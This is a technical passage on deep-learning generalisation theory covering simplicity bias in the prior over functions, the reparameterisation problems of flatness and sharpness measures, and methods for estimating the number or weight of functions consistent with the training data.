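Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated P(f) by drawing up to 10^10 random parameter settings and counting how often each function appeared. Their network for seven-digit inputs used rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, 10^10 draws would almost certainly not produce any function twice.

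Instead, some functions appeared many times. The frequencies closely followed Zipf's law: the r-th most common function had a probability of about 1/(88.7r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2^128. By this formula, the most common function has a probability of about 1%, compared with 3 × 10^−39 under equal weights. If the law holds for all 2^128 functions, P(f) varies by about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, because 10^10 samples cannot measure probabilities far below 10^−10. Drawing the parameters from normal or uniform distributions of different widths made little difference.

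To measure complexity, the researchers wrote each function's 128 outputs as a string, with the inputs in numerical order. A Lempel–Ziv algorithm, similar to those used in file compression, reads the string and builds a dictionary of the patterns it finds. The complexity K is the number of patterns, averaged over a forward and a backward reading, times log2 of the string's length. The two constant functions have the minimum value of 7. Random strings scored as high as 179, even though any of them can be written out in 128 digits, because the measure exaggerates high complexities.

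All the functions with high probability had low complexity. This fits an upper limit from algorithmic information theory, P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK + b), where K is the function's complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on the function. Lempel–Ziv complexity depends on the order of the inputs, but probability was also related to two other measures, the length of the shortest Boolean expression for the function and how often small changes in the input change the output.

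In the supplement to their 2025 paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues describe an earlier theorem that proves a related bias for the simplest networks, perceptrons without a bias term. Under weak assumptions about the weights, every possible number of 1s among the outputs is equally likely. With seven input digits, there are 128 possible numbers, from 0 to 127. Only one function has no 1s, so its probability is 1/128, while all the functions with 64 1s that the perceptron can compute share a total probability of 1/128.

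### Weakening the bias

These results show that random networks favour simple functions, but not that this preference makes trained networks generalise. Some other property of networks might be responsible. Testing this requires changing the preference, which is hard with ReLU networks. Mingard and colleagues found a way to do it with tanh units, which compress their total input into the range from −1 to 1.

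The networks had seven inputs and ten layers of 40 units, with weights drawn from a normal distribution whose standard deviation is proportional to σw. At σw = 1, similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs. At larger σw, the network enters a chaotic regime, in which each layer makes the signals from different inputs less alike. The supplement shows that in the limit of infinite width, depth and σw, the outputs for different inputs become independent. Every function on m inputs then has probability 2^−m, and this uniform prior makes the PAC-Bayes bound useless.

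The researchers drew 10^8 parameter settings at each of several values of σw. The bias was still strong at σw = 8, where they estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions grows with complexity K, roughly as 2^K. If P(f) falls as 2^−K, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. They found nearly this at σw = 1.

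If P(f) falls only as 2^−aK with a below 1, the total probability at complexity K grows as 2^((1−a)K). With a = 0.8, functions of complexity 120 together have about a million times the total probability of those of complexity 20, although each one is far less likely. In the thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) puts a at 1 in the ordered regime and below 1 in the chaotic regime.

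For each target function, Mingard and colleagues then trained a network 1,000 times from different random starts, using 64 of the 128 inputs, until it made no training errors. On simple targets, the networks with σw = 8 made significantly more errors on the other 64 inputs than those with σw = 1. On very complex targets, both did badly. In a test with 100 training examples and 10,000 samples, the σw = 8 network produced only functions with complexity of about 70 or more, while the σw = 1 network stayed at or below that level.

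A further experiment capped the complexity of the functions a learner could choose. With 100 of the 128 outputs fixed, 2^28 functions fit the data, about 268 million, few enough to list. A learner that chose uniformly among those below the cap did best when the cap equalled the target's complexity, and its error rose linearly as the cap rose above that. For the σw = 1 network, raising the cap above the target's complexity made little difference. Its prior already gave complex functions low probability, so it behaved like a learner limited to a small class of functions even though it could express every function.

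Changing σw changes P(f), but it also changes where training starts and may change how it proceeds, so the comparison does not completely isolate the prior. Mingard and colleagues therefore used the prior to predict the result of training. For each complexity, they averaged (1 − error)^m, the chance that a function with that error fits m random examples, over the five most accurate functions they found, then multiplied the total prior probability at that complexity by this average. The calculation uses no information about gradient descent, but it reproduced the main trends in the complexity of the trained functions for three targets and several training set sizes. The choice of five functions is crude, though using one or 50 gave similar predictions.

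The researchers saw the same pattern with handwritten digits from MNIST and small photographs from CIFAR-10. Increasing σw or the number of layers made random networks more complex and trained networks less accurate. When they corrupted 25% or 50% of the MNIST labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank. These networks are too large for the full calculation, so the evidence here is that the results resemble those from the small case.

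### Why the target has to be simple

No prior can make P(S) large for every target. On m given inputs, each parameter setting produces exactly one of the 2^m possible labellings. The values of P(S) for all the labellings therefore add up to 1, and their average is 2^−m for any network. For example, with the eight conjunctions and the inputs 111, 110 and 011, four of the eight labellings have P(S) = 1/4, and the four that label 111 as 0 have P(S) = 0. The average is 1/8, the same as for the unrestricted class.

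A network that favours simple functions therefore has to do worse than an unbiased learner on some other targets. These losses can be hard to notice because they are spread over many functions. Under an ideal measure of complexity, about half of all functions are maximally complex, so if the network does very slightly worse than chance on them, that offsets large gains on the few simple ones.

Parity is one target on which the networks can do worse than chance. Changing any one digit flips its output, so a learner that tends to give similar inputs the same label is systematically wrong. Yet parity is easy to describe in words. Similarly, for five-digit inputs, the function whose outputs repeat the pattern 1001 eight times has low Lempel–Ziv complexity, but it never appeared in 10^8 random networks. The upper limit on P(f) allows this because it keeps complex functions rare without requiring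 every simple function to be common. "Simple" therefore has to mean simple for the network, not just short to describe in some other language.

Whether real targets are simple in this sense is an empirical question. Mingard and colleagues cite estimates that MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, and CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, in about 35. This suggests that the images have a lot of structure, but it does not show that their labels do, since anyone can attach random labels to the same images. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues did so with CIFAR-10 in 2016, changing the target but not the prior P(f). Their networks fitted the random labels perfectly, as they had fitted the real ones, but random labels leave nothing to predict about new images.

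## Why function counts survive a change of parameters and curvature does not

P(f) adds up every parameter setting that computes the function f, wherever it lies in parameter space. An older approach considers only the neighbourhood of the setting that training reached. In *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described an algorithm that searches for flat minima, which lie in large connected regions where the error stays nearly constant. They argued in *Flat Minima* (1997) that these minima correspond to simple networks that overfit little.

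The argument for flat minima uses description length. Suppose each weight lies between 0 and 1. If a weight can vary within a window of width 0.1 without raising the error, about 3.3 bits are enough to specify it, while a window of width 0.001 requires about 10. For a network with 100 weights, the flatter minimum therefore takes over 660 fewer bits to specify. The total number of bits is the negative logarithm (to base 2) of the probability that a uniformly drawn setting of the weights lands in the region these windows define, so this first version of flatness resembles a local P(f).

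Later researchers mostly measured flatness by curvature, using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its eigenvalues give the curvature in different directions, and its trace is their sum. Others used the largest rise in loss within a fixed distance of the minimum.

### Sharpening a minimum without changing the function

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) showed that all these measures have a problem in ReLU networks. Multiplying the weights into a hidden layer by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number changes the curvature, even though the network still computes the same function.

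The smallest example is a network with one hidden unit, f(x) = v·relu(w·x), and one training example, x = 1 with label 1. For positive w, the loss is ½(vw − 1)², which is zero whenever vw = 1. All of these settings compute the same function, relu(x). At each of these minima, the second derivatives are v² for w, w² for v, and 1 for the mixed term. The matrix of second derivatives therefore has eigenvalue 0 along the curve vw = 1 and eigenvalue v² + w² perpendicular to it.

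| w | v | Output for x = 3 | Top curvature | Loss after adding 0.1 to v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3 | 4.25 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 3 | 100.01 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 3 | 10,000.0001 | 50 |

Dinh and colleagues proved that, in a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, any minimum with non-zero curvature has other parameter settings that compute the same function but have arbitrarily high curvature. In deeper networks, the same method can sharpen many directions at once. It also makes the measure based on a fixed distance unreliable, because it can shrink the incoming weights until a short step sets them all to zero, and the network then gives the same output for every input.

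The original measure, the size of the low-loss region, has a different problem, which is that it can be infinite. In the example, the loss is below 0.005 wherever vw is between 0.9 and 1.1. This strip has an area of 0.2 × ln 10, or about 0.46, between w = 1 and w = 10. It has the same area between 10 and 100, between 100 and 1,000, and so on, so its total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues showed that this happens at every minimum of such a network where neither layer's weights are all zero, so by this measure all those minima are equally flat. P(f) avoids this because it weights the region by a probability distribution. If w and v come from standard normal distributions, a random draw lands in the strip with w positive about 1.3% of the time.

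### Why the count stays the same

To prove that a count of functions is invariant, let Θ be the set of parameter settings and F the set of functions they compute. A reparameterisation introduces a new set of settings, Ψ, and a rule g that maps each new setting ψ to an old one, g(ψ), that computes the same function. Suppose g reaches every setting in Θ.

Every function that a new setting ψ computes is in F, because g(ψ) is in Θ. Conversely, every function in F comes from some old setting θ, and some ψ has g(ψ) = θ, so that ψ computes the same function. The old and new settings therefore compute the same set of functions. Whether a function fits the training data depends only on the function, so the number that fit stays the same.

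The argument still holds if g maps many new settings to one old setting. It also applies to anything else defined on F alone, such as the VC dimension, and to Bennett's weakness once the language is fixed. Rescaling a trained network is an even simpler case, because it moves from one setting in Θ to another without changing F.

One can also state the result in terms of groups of parameter settings. *Calibrating your confidence* (2026) puts two settings in the same group if a smooth path connects them along which the predictions on given inputs never change. These groups divide up the whole parameter space, and each is treated as a single point. There can be more groups than functions, because settings in different groups can compute the same function. For example, a network with two hidden units can compute |x| as relu(x) + relu(−x). Either unit can handle the positive inputs, but moving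 smoothly from one arrangement to the other would require a weight to pass through zero, which would change the function. The two arrangements are therefore in different groups.

### Why P(f) needs its distribution carried over

P(f) is invariant only if the probability distribution is transformed along with the parameters. Suppose a model has one parameter, t, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. It computes function A if t is below 0.5 and function B otherwise, so P(A) is 0.5. If we rewrite the parameter as s = t², the model computes A when s is below 0.25, and there are still two functions. P(A) is still 0.5 if s keeps the distribution it gets from t, but it falls to 0.25 if s is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 instead.

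Drawing t uniformly and squaring it to get s leaves P(A) at 0.5, because s falls below 0.25 half the time. The distribution of s is then uneven, with density 1/(2√s). Drawing s uniformly from 0 to 1 instead lowers P(A) to 0.25. A uniform distribution over s = t^10 would give 0.001, and one over s = √t would give 0.71. The choice of power can give A any probability strictly between 0 and 1, and so make either function more probable than the other. If only A fits the training data, P(S) changes by the same amount as P(A), and any bound that uses P(S) changes too.

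P(f) therefore depends on the distribution the parameters are drawn from, but not on how they are written. Sampling uniformly over t gives different results from sampling uniformly over s, so "uniform over the parameters" is not a neutral choice.

Rescaling a trained network does not change the distribution, so it does not change P(f). Zhang, Reid and colleagues (2021), in *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization*, showed this with a small network trained to sort handwritten digits into two groups from 500 images. It reached zero training error after 140 passes through the data. After 639 passes, the researchers rescaled its weights by a factor of 5.9. The sharpness jumped, but their estimate of P(f) did not change at first, because it uses only the labels that the network gives to a set of images, and rescaling does not change those labels.

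### What a function count still depends on

The number of functions that fit the data doesn't depend on the parameters, but it still depends on three other choices. One is the set of inputs. Suppose each rule outputs 1 when a number is at or above some cut-off and 0 otherwise, and the training data are 2→0 and 9→1. If the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, the cut-off can be any whole number from 3 to 9, so 7 rules fit. If the inputs also include the halves, 14 rules fit. If they include all real numbers, infinitely many do. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by using only the training and test images as inputs, so two networks that agree on those images count as the same function.

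Whether two classifiers compute the same function also depends on what counts as the output. If one gives a picture a 51% probability of being a cat and the other gives it 99%, they compute the same function when the output is a label, but different functions when it is a probability. In the same experiment, sharpness continued to fall for hundreds of passes after the network reached zero training error, while the function from pictures to labels and its P(f) stayed the same. The loss, which depends on the probabilities, also continued to fall, so the function from pictures to probabilities was still changing. Dinh's rescaling is a clearer example of sharpness changing while the function stays the same, because it preserves the exact numerical outputs.

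The count also depends on the hypothesis class, which a change of parameters can alter unintentionally. In the one-unit network with positive weights, one can store v and w separately or store only their product. If the stored numbers can be any positive real numbers, both versions express the same functions. But if v and w must be whole numbers from 1 to 3, and the stored product a whole number from 1 to 9, the first version expresses 6 functions and the second expresses 9. The invariance proof does not apply here because the second version expresses functions that the first cannot.

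### Whether curvature can be a cause

In *Are Flat Minima an Illusion?*, Bennett draws the strong conclusion from rescaling that if someone can manufacture the geometry of weight space from nothing, "it cannot be the cause of anything".

This is right about a finished network, because its function alone determines its accuracy on new inputs. But the conclusion does not follow for a network that is still training, because training runs in one fixed parameterisation and each step depends on the slope of the loss with respect to those parameters.

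In the one-unit network, the effect of gradient descent on a function depends on which parameters represent it. Suppose the network computes 1.1 × relu(x) and the step size is 0.1. If w = 1 and v = 1.1, the next step changes the slope of the function from 1.1 to about 1.08, which is closer to the correct value of 1. If w = 10 and v = 0.11, the function is the same, but the next step changes its slope to about 0.10, and the step after that changes it to about 9.1.

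Near a minimum, each step of gradient descent generally multiplies the remaining distance in the most curved direction by 1 − ηλ, where η is the step size and λ is the top curvature. This distance shrinks only if λ is below 2/η, so training with large steps cannot settle at a very sharp minimum unless it lands on one exactly.

Curvature can determine which function training finds. Consider a network with two inputs, f = v1·relu(w1·x1) + v2·relu(w2·x2), and one training example, x1 = 1 and x2 = 3 with label 1. For positive inputs and weights, the output is a1·x1 + a2·x2, where a1 = v1w1 and a2 = v2w2. Any function with a1 + 3a2 = 1 fits the example. The top curvature at a minimum is v1² + w1² + 9(v2² + w2²). The lowest value that rescaling the weights can reach without changing the function is 2a1 + 18a2, which equals 6 − 4a1 when the function fits.

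In this example, curvature affects the prediction even without any rescaling. A function that relies mostly on x1, with a1 = 0.9, has a minimum curvature of 2.4, while one that relies mostly on x2, with a1 = 0.1, has a minimum of 5.6. With a step size of 0.5, training is stable only up to a curvature of 4, so gradient descent can settle on the first function but not on the second, although both fit the data. On the new input x1 = 1, x2 = 0, the first function gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

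In this example, avoiding sharp minima helps if the label depends on x1 but hurts if it depends on x2, so the example does not show that flatter is better. The difference in curvature also depends on the units of measurement. If x2 is a length of 3 feet, it is 1 yard, and in yards every function that fits has the same minimum curvature, 2. The number of functions that fit does not change with the units. Dinh and colleagues raised the related problem that preprocessing the inputs can change measures based on how steeply a network's output changes with its input.

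When Zhang and colleagues continued training their rescaled network, the steep gradients pushed it out of the zero-error region, but it soon returned to nearly the same function, so the extra sharpness had no lasting effect in that run. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports synthetic tasks in which both sharp and flat models generalise perfectly, and proposes that sharpness reflects the complexity of the function learned. If so, curvature could accompany good or bad generalisation without causing either.

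### The limit on flattening

Dinh's rescaling can make a minimum arbitrarily sharp, but there is a limit to how flat it can make one. In the one-unit example, v² + w² is at least 2vw, which is 2. So although some sharp networks generalise well, it does not follow that the flattest networks can generalise badly.

Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026) studied this lower limit in *Flatness and Generalization*. Their networks have one hidden layer and learn a multi-index model, in which the label depends on only a few weighted sums of the inputs. The inputs are normally distributed, and there are as many examples as input dimensions. The researchers measure sharpness by the trace of the Hessian.

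They first work out how far rescaling can flatten a given network. For ReLUs, they rescale each hidden unit so that its vector of incoming weights has length 1. The lowest possible sharpness is then proportional to the sum of the absolute outgoing weights times the square root of the number of inputs, up to logarithmic factors. This agrees with the one-unit example, where the limit is twice the outgoing weight.

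Some networks fit the training data but predict badly because their hidden units point away from the directions that determine the label. For ReLUs, even after the most favourable rescaling, the sharpness of these networks exceeds the lowest possible value by a factor that grows roughly as √n, where n is the number of examples. So although rescaling can make a good network look as sharp as a bad one, it cannot make these bad networks as flat as the flattest good ones.

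Vardhan and colleagues also prove that every network close to the minimum sharpness generalises, with an error that shrinks as n grows. The result requires the label noise to shrink as n grows and a network of the same type to approximate the true function very closely. It does not cover networks of intermediate sharpness. The researchers acknowledge that other papers give examples of flattest solutions that generalise badly, but argue that those examples depend on special discrete inputs, which normally distributed data almost never resemble.

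The lowest sharpness over all rescalings does not depend on where training stopped along a curve such as vw = 1, but it still depends on the parameterisation. If the product vw is stored as a single parameter, the curvature in the one-unit example is 1 and rescaling is impossible.

### Measures that take the size of the weights into account

Another solution is to measure changes relative to the size of the weights. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) multiplies a layer's curvature by the squared norm of its weights. In the one-unit network, the curvature for w is v², so the product is v²w², which is 1 at every minimum. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, calls adaptive sharpness the most prominent invariant definition. Adaptive sharpness scales the allowed change in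 each weight by the weight's size. If both weights in the one-unit network grow by 1%, the loss rises from 0 to about 0.0002, whether w is 1 or 10.

Zhang and colleagues point out that scaling curvature by the norm of a whole layer does not correct for rescaling a single hidden unit. Suppose the one-unit network gets a second hidden unit, all four weights are 1, and the label is 2. The squared norm of the incoming weights and the trace of their curvature are both 2, so their product is 4. Multiplying one unit's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves the function unchanged but raises the product to 101 × 1.01, or about 102.

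Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2021), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, correct this by comparing every pair of units in a layer. If w_s is the list of weights into unit s, and H_s,s′ is the block of second derivatives for units s and s′, their measure is

κ = Σ ⟨w_s, w_s′⟩ Tr(H_s,s′), summed over all pairs s and s′,

where ⟨w_s, w_s′⟩ is the inner product and Tr is the trace. In the two-unit example, this gives 4 before and after the change. When the chosen layer is deeper in the network, rescaling the units that feed into it can still change κ, so the researchers first standardise the outputs of those units.

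Petzka and colleagues also explain when such a measure should be related to generalisation. Changing a layer's weights slightly has the same effect as slightly changing the features that enter the layer. A flat minimum is therefore one at which the loss stays low when the features change slightly and the labels stay the same. This is useful only if similar features have the same label and the training examples represent the data well. Parity violates the first condition on the raw inputs, because changing one digit always changes the label. In their experiments on synthetic data, the relation between flatness and generalisation disappeared as this condition failed, so invariance is not enough to relate this measure to generalisation either.

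Replacing an invariant measure with a formula that is easier to compute can also lose the invariance. Opazo (2026), in *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function*, studied an upper bound that other researchers use in place of relative flatness for the last layer of a classifier. This layer gives each class a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, with two classes and one feature whose value is 1, weights of 1 and −1 give the same probabilities as weights of 11 and 9. Relative flatness is also the same for both pairs, but the upper bound contains the sum of the squared weights, which rises from 2 to 202.

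The discrepancy matters when the formula is part of training. Researchers had added it to the loss to test whether flatness causes generalisation. Opazo proved that the added term can push two settings of the weights that compute the same function towards different functions, and confirmed this in 45 paired tests of a single training step. So an effect on generalisation in such an experiment might come from an arbitrary choice of weights rather than from flatness. Subtracting the average weight from every class's weights before calculating the formula prevents this.

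### Carrying the metric over

*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig, 2023) takes a more general approach. Curvature measures how fast the slope changes per unit of distance, so it depends on a metric, which is a rule for measuring distance. Researchers usually assume the ordinary metric without stating it. When they change the parameters, they transform the loss but forget to transform the metric.

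Suppose the curvature with respect to t is 4, and someone rewrites the parameter as s = 10t. The ordinary formula now gives 4/100 = 0.04. But a step of length 1 in s is a step of only 0.1 in t, so its squared length measured in t is 0.01. Dividing 0.04 by 0.01 gives 4 again. With many parameters, the equivalent calculation is G⁻¹H, where H is the Hessian and G is the matrix of the metric. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the new parameters with respect to the old ones, then at a minimum H becomes J⁻ᵀHJ⁻¹ and G becomes J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹. The product G⁻¹H therefore becomes J(G⁻¹H)J⁻¹, which has the same trace, determinant and eigenvalues as G⁻¹H.

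Curvature can be made invariant to a change of parameters under any metric, as long as the metric is transformed correctly. Kristiadi and colleagues show that the same treatment makes the path of gradient descent invariant in the limit of small steps. In one experiment, they used a standard curvature approximation to estimate a network's log marginal likelihood and got −212.7. After they rewrote the same network with weight normalisation, which stores the length and direction of the weights separately, the uncorrected formula gave −227.1, although the training loss was identical. Someone who used the uncorrected numbers to choose between models could prefer one because of how its weights were stored.

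The method resembles carrying the distribution over from t to s. Both keep the result unchanged by carrying over something chosen in the original parameters, and that choice still needs a justification.

The method also does not solve the problem of rescaling a trained network. Kristiadi and colleagues distinguish between changing the coordinates that describe every setting and moving from one setting to another that computes the same function. They treat only the first and leave the second to future work. Moving a network from w = 1, v = 1 to w = 10, v = 0.1 still raises its curvature from 2 to 100.01 if the ordinary metric stays in place.

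### Using the model's predictions to define distance

The Fisher information matrix provides a metric that measures how much the model's output probabilities change when the parameters move slightly. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima* (Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta, 2026) defines sharpness as the trace of G⁻¹H, where G is the Fisher matrix, and proves that it is invariant by the cancellation described above.

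The proof requires G to have an inverse. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that it has none in networks with more parameters than the data can determine, because some directions in parameter space leave the predictions unchanged. For example, if the output of the one-unit network is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, the Fisher matrix G at a minimum has the entries v², 1, 1 and w², and its determinant is v²w² − 1 = 0. G also equals the Hessian H there, so the measure divides the curvature by itself. Even if we ignore the direction that leaves the predictions unchanged, the trace of G⁻¹H is therefore 1 at every minimum, which is invariant but contains no information about the function.

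Ahmed and colleagues assume that the Fisher matrix has an inverse near every minimum, and that the network has more parameters than it needs and fits the data perfectly. These assumptions are hard to satisfy together. In their experiments, they use only the diagonal of the matrix and add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. They acknowledge that this version is only approximately invariant. With a constant of 0.01, this version would give 1.98 for the one-unit network at w = 1 and 1.50 at w = 10.

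### Counting distributions that data can tell apart

The Fisher matrix can also be used to count when a model has infinitely many settings. Balasubramanian's *A Geometric Formulation of Occam's Razor For Inference of Parametric Distributions* (1996) treats a model as a surface in the space of all probability distributions and derives a natural way to measure distance and volume on it. In 2000, Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt used this to measure a model's complexity by how many of its distributions a given amount of data could distinguish.

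For example, a coin with an unknown probability θ of heads has Fisher information 1/(θ(1 − θ)). The number of distinguishable coins is proportional to the integral of the square root of the Fisher information from θ = 0 to 1, which is π. With the usual constant, √(N/2π) for N tosses, the number is about 12.5 for 100 tosses and 125 for 10,000. About three times as many of these coins lie between θ = 0 and 0.1 as between 0.5 and 0.6, because a given difference in θ is easier to detect near 0.

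If we write θ as sin²φ, with φ between 0 and π/2, the Fisher information becomes 4 everywhere. The integral of its square root is 2 × π/2, which is still π, so the count is the same. We didn't have to choose a distribution beforehand and convert it to the new parameter. A uniform distribution over θ and one over φ can assign different probabilities to the same set of coins, while the Fisher volume gives equally distinguishable sets of coins the same weight in both parameters.

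The count still depends on the number of observations, which sets how finely distributions can be distinguished, and, for models that take inputs, on which inputs occur. It also serves a different purpose from P(S) or weakness. *The Use of MDL to Select among Computational Models of Cognition*, by Myung, Pitt and colleagues, uses this geometry to choose between models of human thinking by description length. A model that contains more distinguishable distributions receives a larger penalty, much as a larger class requires more examples in the finite-class bound.

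This solution does not extend directly to large neural networks. The volume formula uses the determinant of the Fisher matrix, which is zero wherever moving the parameters in some direction leaves the predictions unchanged. The formula therefore gives the one-unit network a volume of zero, even though that network can express a different function for every positive value of vw. The learning coefficient, which describes how quickly the volume of low-loss settings shrinks as the permitted loss falls, is still well defined in such cases.

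## Estimating the number or weight of consistent functions in large networks

Reparameterising a network doesn't change the number of functions that fit the data, but that number is not always informative. MNIST and CIFAR-10 each have ten classes and 10,000 test images, so there are 10^10000 ways to label each test set. If a network can combine every one of these labellings with the correct training labels, 10^10000 functions fit the training data. The count would be the same if the training labels were random, so it provides no information about generalisation. The weight of the functions is more informative, whether it is P(S) for all the functions that fit or P(f) for a particular one.

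The direct way to estimate P(S) is to draw random parameters and record how often the network fits the data. Blind guessing gets 50 binary labels right about once in 10^15 tries, which would take 36 years at a million tries per second. Random networks fit simple targets more often than this, but still too rarely for sampling to be practical. A P(S) of 2^−100 is large enough for a useful error bound with 1,000 examples, but one success would take about 10^30 draws on average.

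### Where counting works

A computer can easily list all 256 functions of three binary digits. Larger classes require a way to rule out many members at once, which decision trees allow. A decision tree sorts inputs through a series of yes/no questions, and each path ends at a leaf that gives the label. There are more than 9 × 10^20 trees with ten binary features and at most four questions per path.

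*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (Xin, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for listing all the trees that are nearly as good as the best one. A tree's score is the fraction of training examples it misclassifies plus a fixed penalty for each leaf. The Rashomon set contains every tree whose score is within a chosen percentage of the best. The name comes from Leo Breiman's term "Rashomon effect", which describes many different models explaining the same data about equally well.

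The search builds trees from the top and drops a partial tree once its finished leaves make an acceptable score impossible. Suppose the best score is 0.10, the margin is 15% and the penalty is 0.005 per leaf, so the highest acceptable score is 0.115. If a partial tree has five leaves and the finished ones already misclassify 10% of the examples, its score will be at least 0.125, so the search can discard it and every tree that extends it.

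With the same margin and penalty, the Rashomon set for COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, contained 10^12 trees. These are too many to store one by one, so Xin and colleagues use a compact form that groups trees and subtrees with equal scores, and they can sample uniformly from the set. The full calculation still takes a lot of computation. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) describes a much faster approximation that usually recovers almost the whole set. *ArborEnum* (2026) extends exact listing to features with continuous values, which earlier methods first had to convert to yes/no features. It also shows that a coarse conversion can miss many trees.

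A Rashomon set differs slightly from a version space because its members may make some training errors. Its members are also trees instead of functions, so the same function can appear more than once. For example, a tree for "x1 and x2" can split on x1 first or x2 first. The two trees each have three leaves and compute the same function, but the set includes both.

For linear classifiers, we can measure the volume of the weight settings that fit the data instead of listing the consistent functions. Suppose each weight lies between −1 and 1. If an example has label 1, the weighted sum of its inputs must be positive, so the weights that fit it lie on one side of a flat plane through the cube of possible weights. The settings that fit all the examples therefore form a convex region, meaning the straight line between any two of them stays inside it.

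In 1988, Martin Dyer and Alan Frieze proved that computing the exact volume of such a region is #P-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Approximating the volume is much easier. Dyer, Frieze and Ravi Kannan soon found a randomised algorithm that estimates the volume of a convex region to within any chosen percentage, in a time that grows only as a power of the number of dimensions.

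Such algorithms write a tiny volume as a product of larger ratios. In the earlier perceptron with normally distributed weights and no bias term, half of all weight settings fit 111→1. Of these, 80% also fit 110→1, and 21% of those that fit both also fit 011→0, so the fraction that fits all three is 0.083. If each of 50 examples halves the region, estimating each ratio from 10,000 samples takes 500,000 samples in total instead of 10^15 tries, with a combined error of about 7%.

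To sample from a region too small to hit by chance, the algorithm starts at a point inside it and takes random steps that stay inside. Convexity guarantees that this walk spreads through the whole region reasonably quickly. The result is still a weight, not a count. The perceptron's 0.083 is the total weight of four functions, but we can't work out the number of functions from it.

### Why these methods fail for deep networks

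The search over trees works because errors in a finished leaf remain, whatever happens in the rest of the tree. A network has no equivalent of a finished leaf, because each weight can affect the output for almost every input. Setting the values of a few weights therefore rarely shows that the final network must fit the data poorly.

The volume method fails because the set of weights that fit the data is not convex. In the one-unit network from the previous section, which computes v·relu(w·x), the settings w = 10, v = 0.1 and w = 0.1, v = 10 both fit perfectly. Their average, w = v = 5.05, outputs about 25.5 where the label is 1. In larger networks, swapping two hidden units together with their weights leaves the function unchanged, but a setting halfway between the two arrangements usually computes a different function. A random walk can therefore spend a very long time near one solution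 without reaching the others.

Wang–Landau sampling estimates how much of parameter space lies at each level of error. The other main methods replace the network with an idealised one or measure only the neighbourhood of a single solution.

### Gaussian processes: the weight of all consistent functions

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimate P(S) by treating the network as infinitely wide. If its weights are independent and normally distributed, its outputs on any fixed list of inputs follow a joint normal distribution, a model called a Gaussian process. P(S) can then be estimated from the distribution of the m outputs for the training examples instead of the distribution of millions of parameters.

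The first step is to calculate how strongly the outputs for each pair of inputs vary together. For simple fully connected networks, there is a formula for this covariance. For more complicated designs, *Generalization bounds for deep learning* estimates it by running many randomly initialised networks on the training inputs.

If a positive output means label 1, then P(S) is the probability that all m outputs have the correct sign. Suppose the outputs for two similar pictures have a correlation of 0.9. The chance that both are positive is 0.43, and the chance that only the first is positive is 0.07. Without the correlation, both chances would be 0.25. Such a network therefore gives more weight to functions that assign the same label to similar pictures.

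This probability has no simple formula when m is large. The set of outputs with the correct signs is convex, so the slow but reliable methods for convex regions would work in principle. The researchers instead use expectation propagation, which replaces the sign requirement for each example with a smooth approximation and adjusts these approximations until they are consistent with one another. Expectation propagation is faster but has no guarantee of accuracy, and the researchers report that it appears to introduce systematic errors.

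Valle Pérez and colleagues checked the Gaussian process by sampling labellings from it and from a real network, then comparing how often each labelling appeared. This check can cover only labellings common enough to appear in a sample, but the method is meant to estimate far smaller probabilities.

The calculation also takes more time and memory as the training set grows. Its running time rises with the cube of the number of examples, m, so twice as many examples take eight times as long. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* gives the practical limit as roughly 100,000 examples, at which the covariance matrix has 10 billion entries.

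This method comes closer to the intended quantity than the others described here for large networks. It adds up the weight of every consistent function, wherever its parameters lie. The same calculation gives P(f) with a function's labels on a chosen list of inputs in place of the training labels. But the result describes an infinitely wide network, so it cannot show any effect of width.

Zhang and Louis acknowledge a related objection, that the estimate may measure how well the Gaussian process suits the data rather than how well the network does. Real networks can learn new features of the data during training, which the Gaussian process cannot represent. They say that finding function-based estimates that work for modern networks is a major open challenge.

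### Local volume: the region around one trained network

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose start from a trained network, which they call the anchor. They estimate how likely a random draw from the initialisation distribution is to land in the region around the anchor where networks behave almost identically to it.

The difference in behaviour is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two networks' output probabilities on a set of inputs, and the cutoff is usually 0.01. The region consists of all settings reachable from the anchor in a straight line without crossing the cutoff.

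To measure the region, Scherlis and Belrose pick random directions and search along each one for the distance r at which the divergence reaches the cutoff. In two dimensions, the area is π times the average of r². With n parameters, the volume is proportional to the average of r^n. Some regions have infinite volume, for example because certain pixels are blank in every image and their weights have no effect. They therefore count each point along the line in proportion to its probability under the initialisation distribution.

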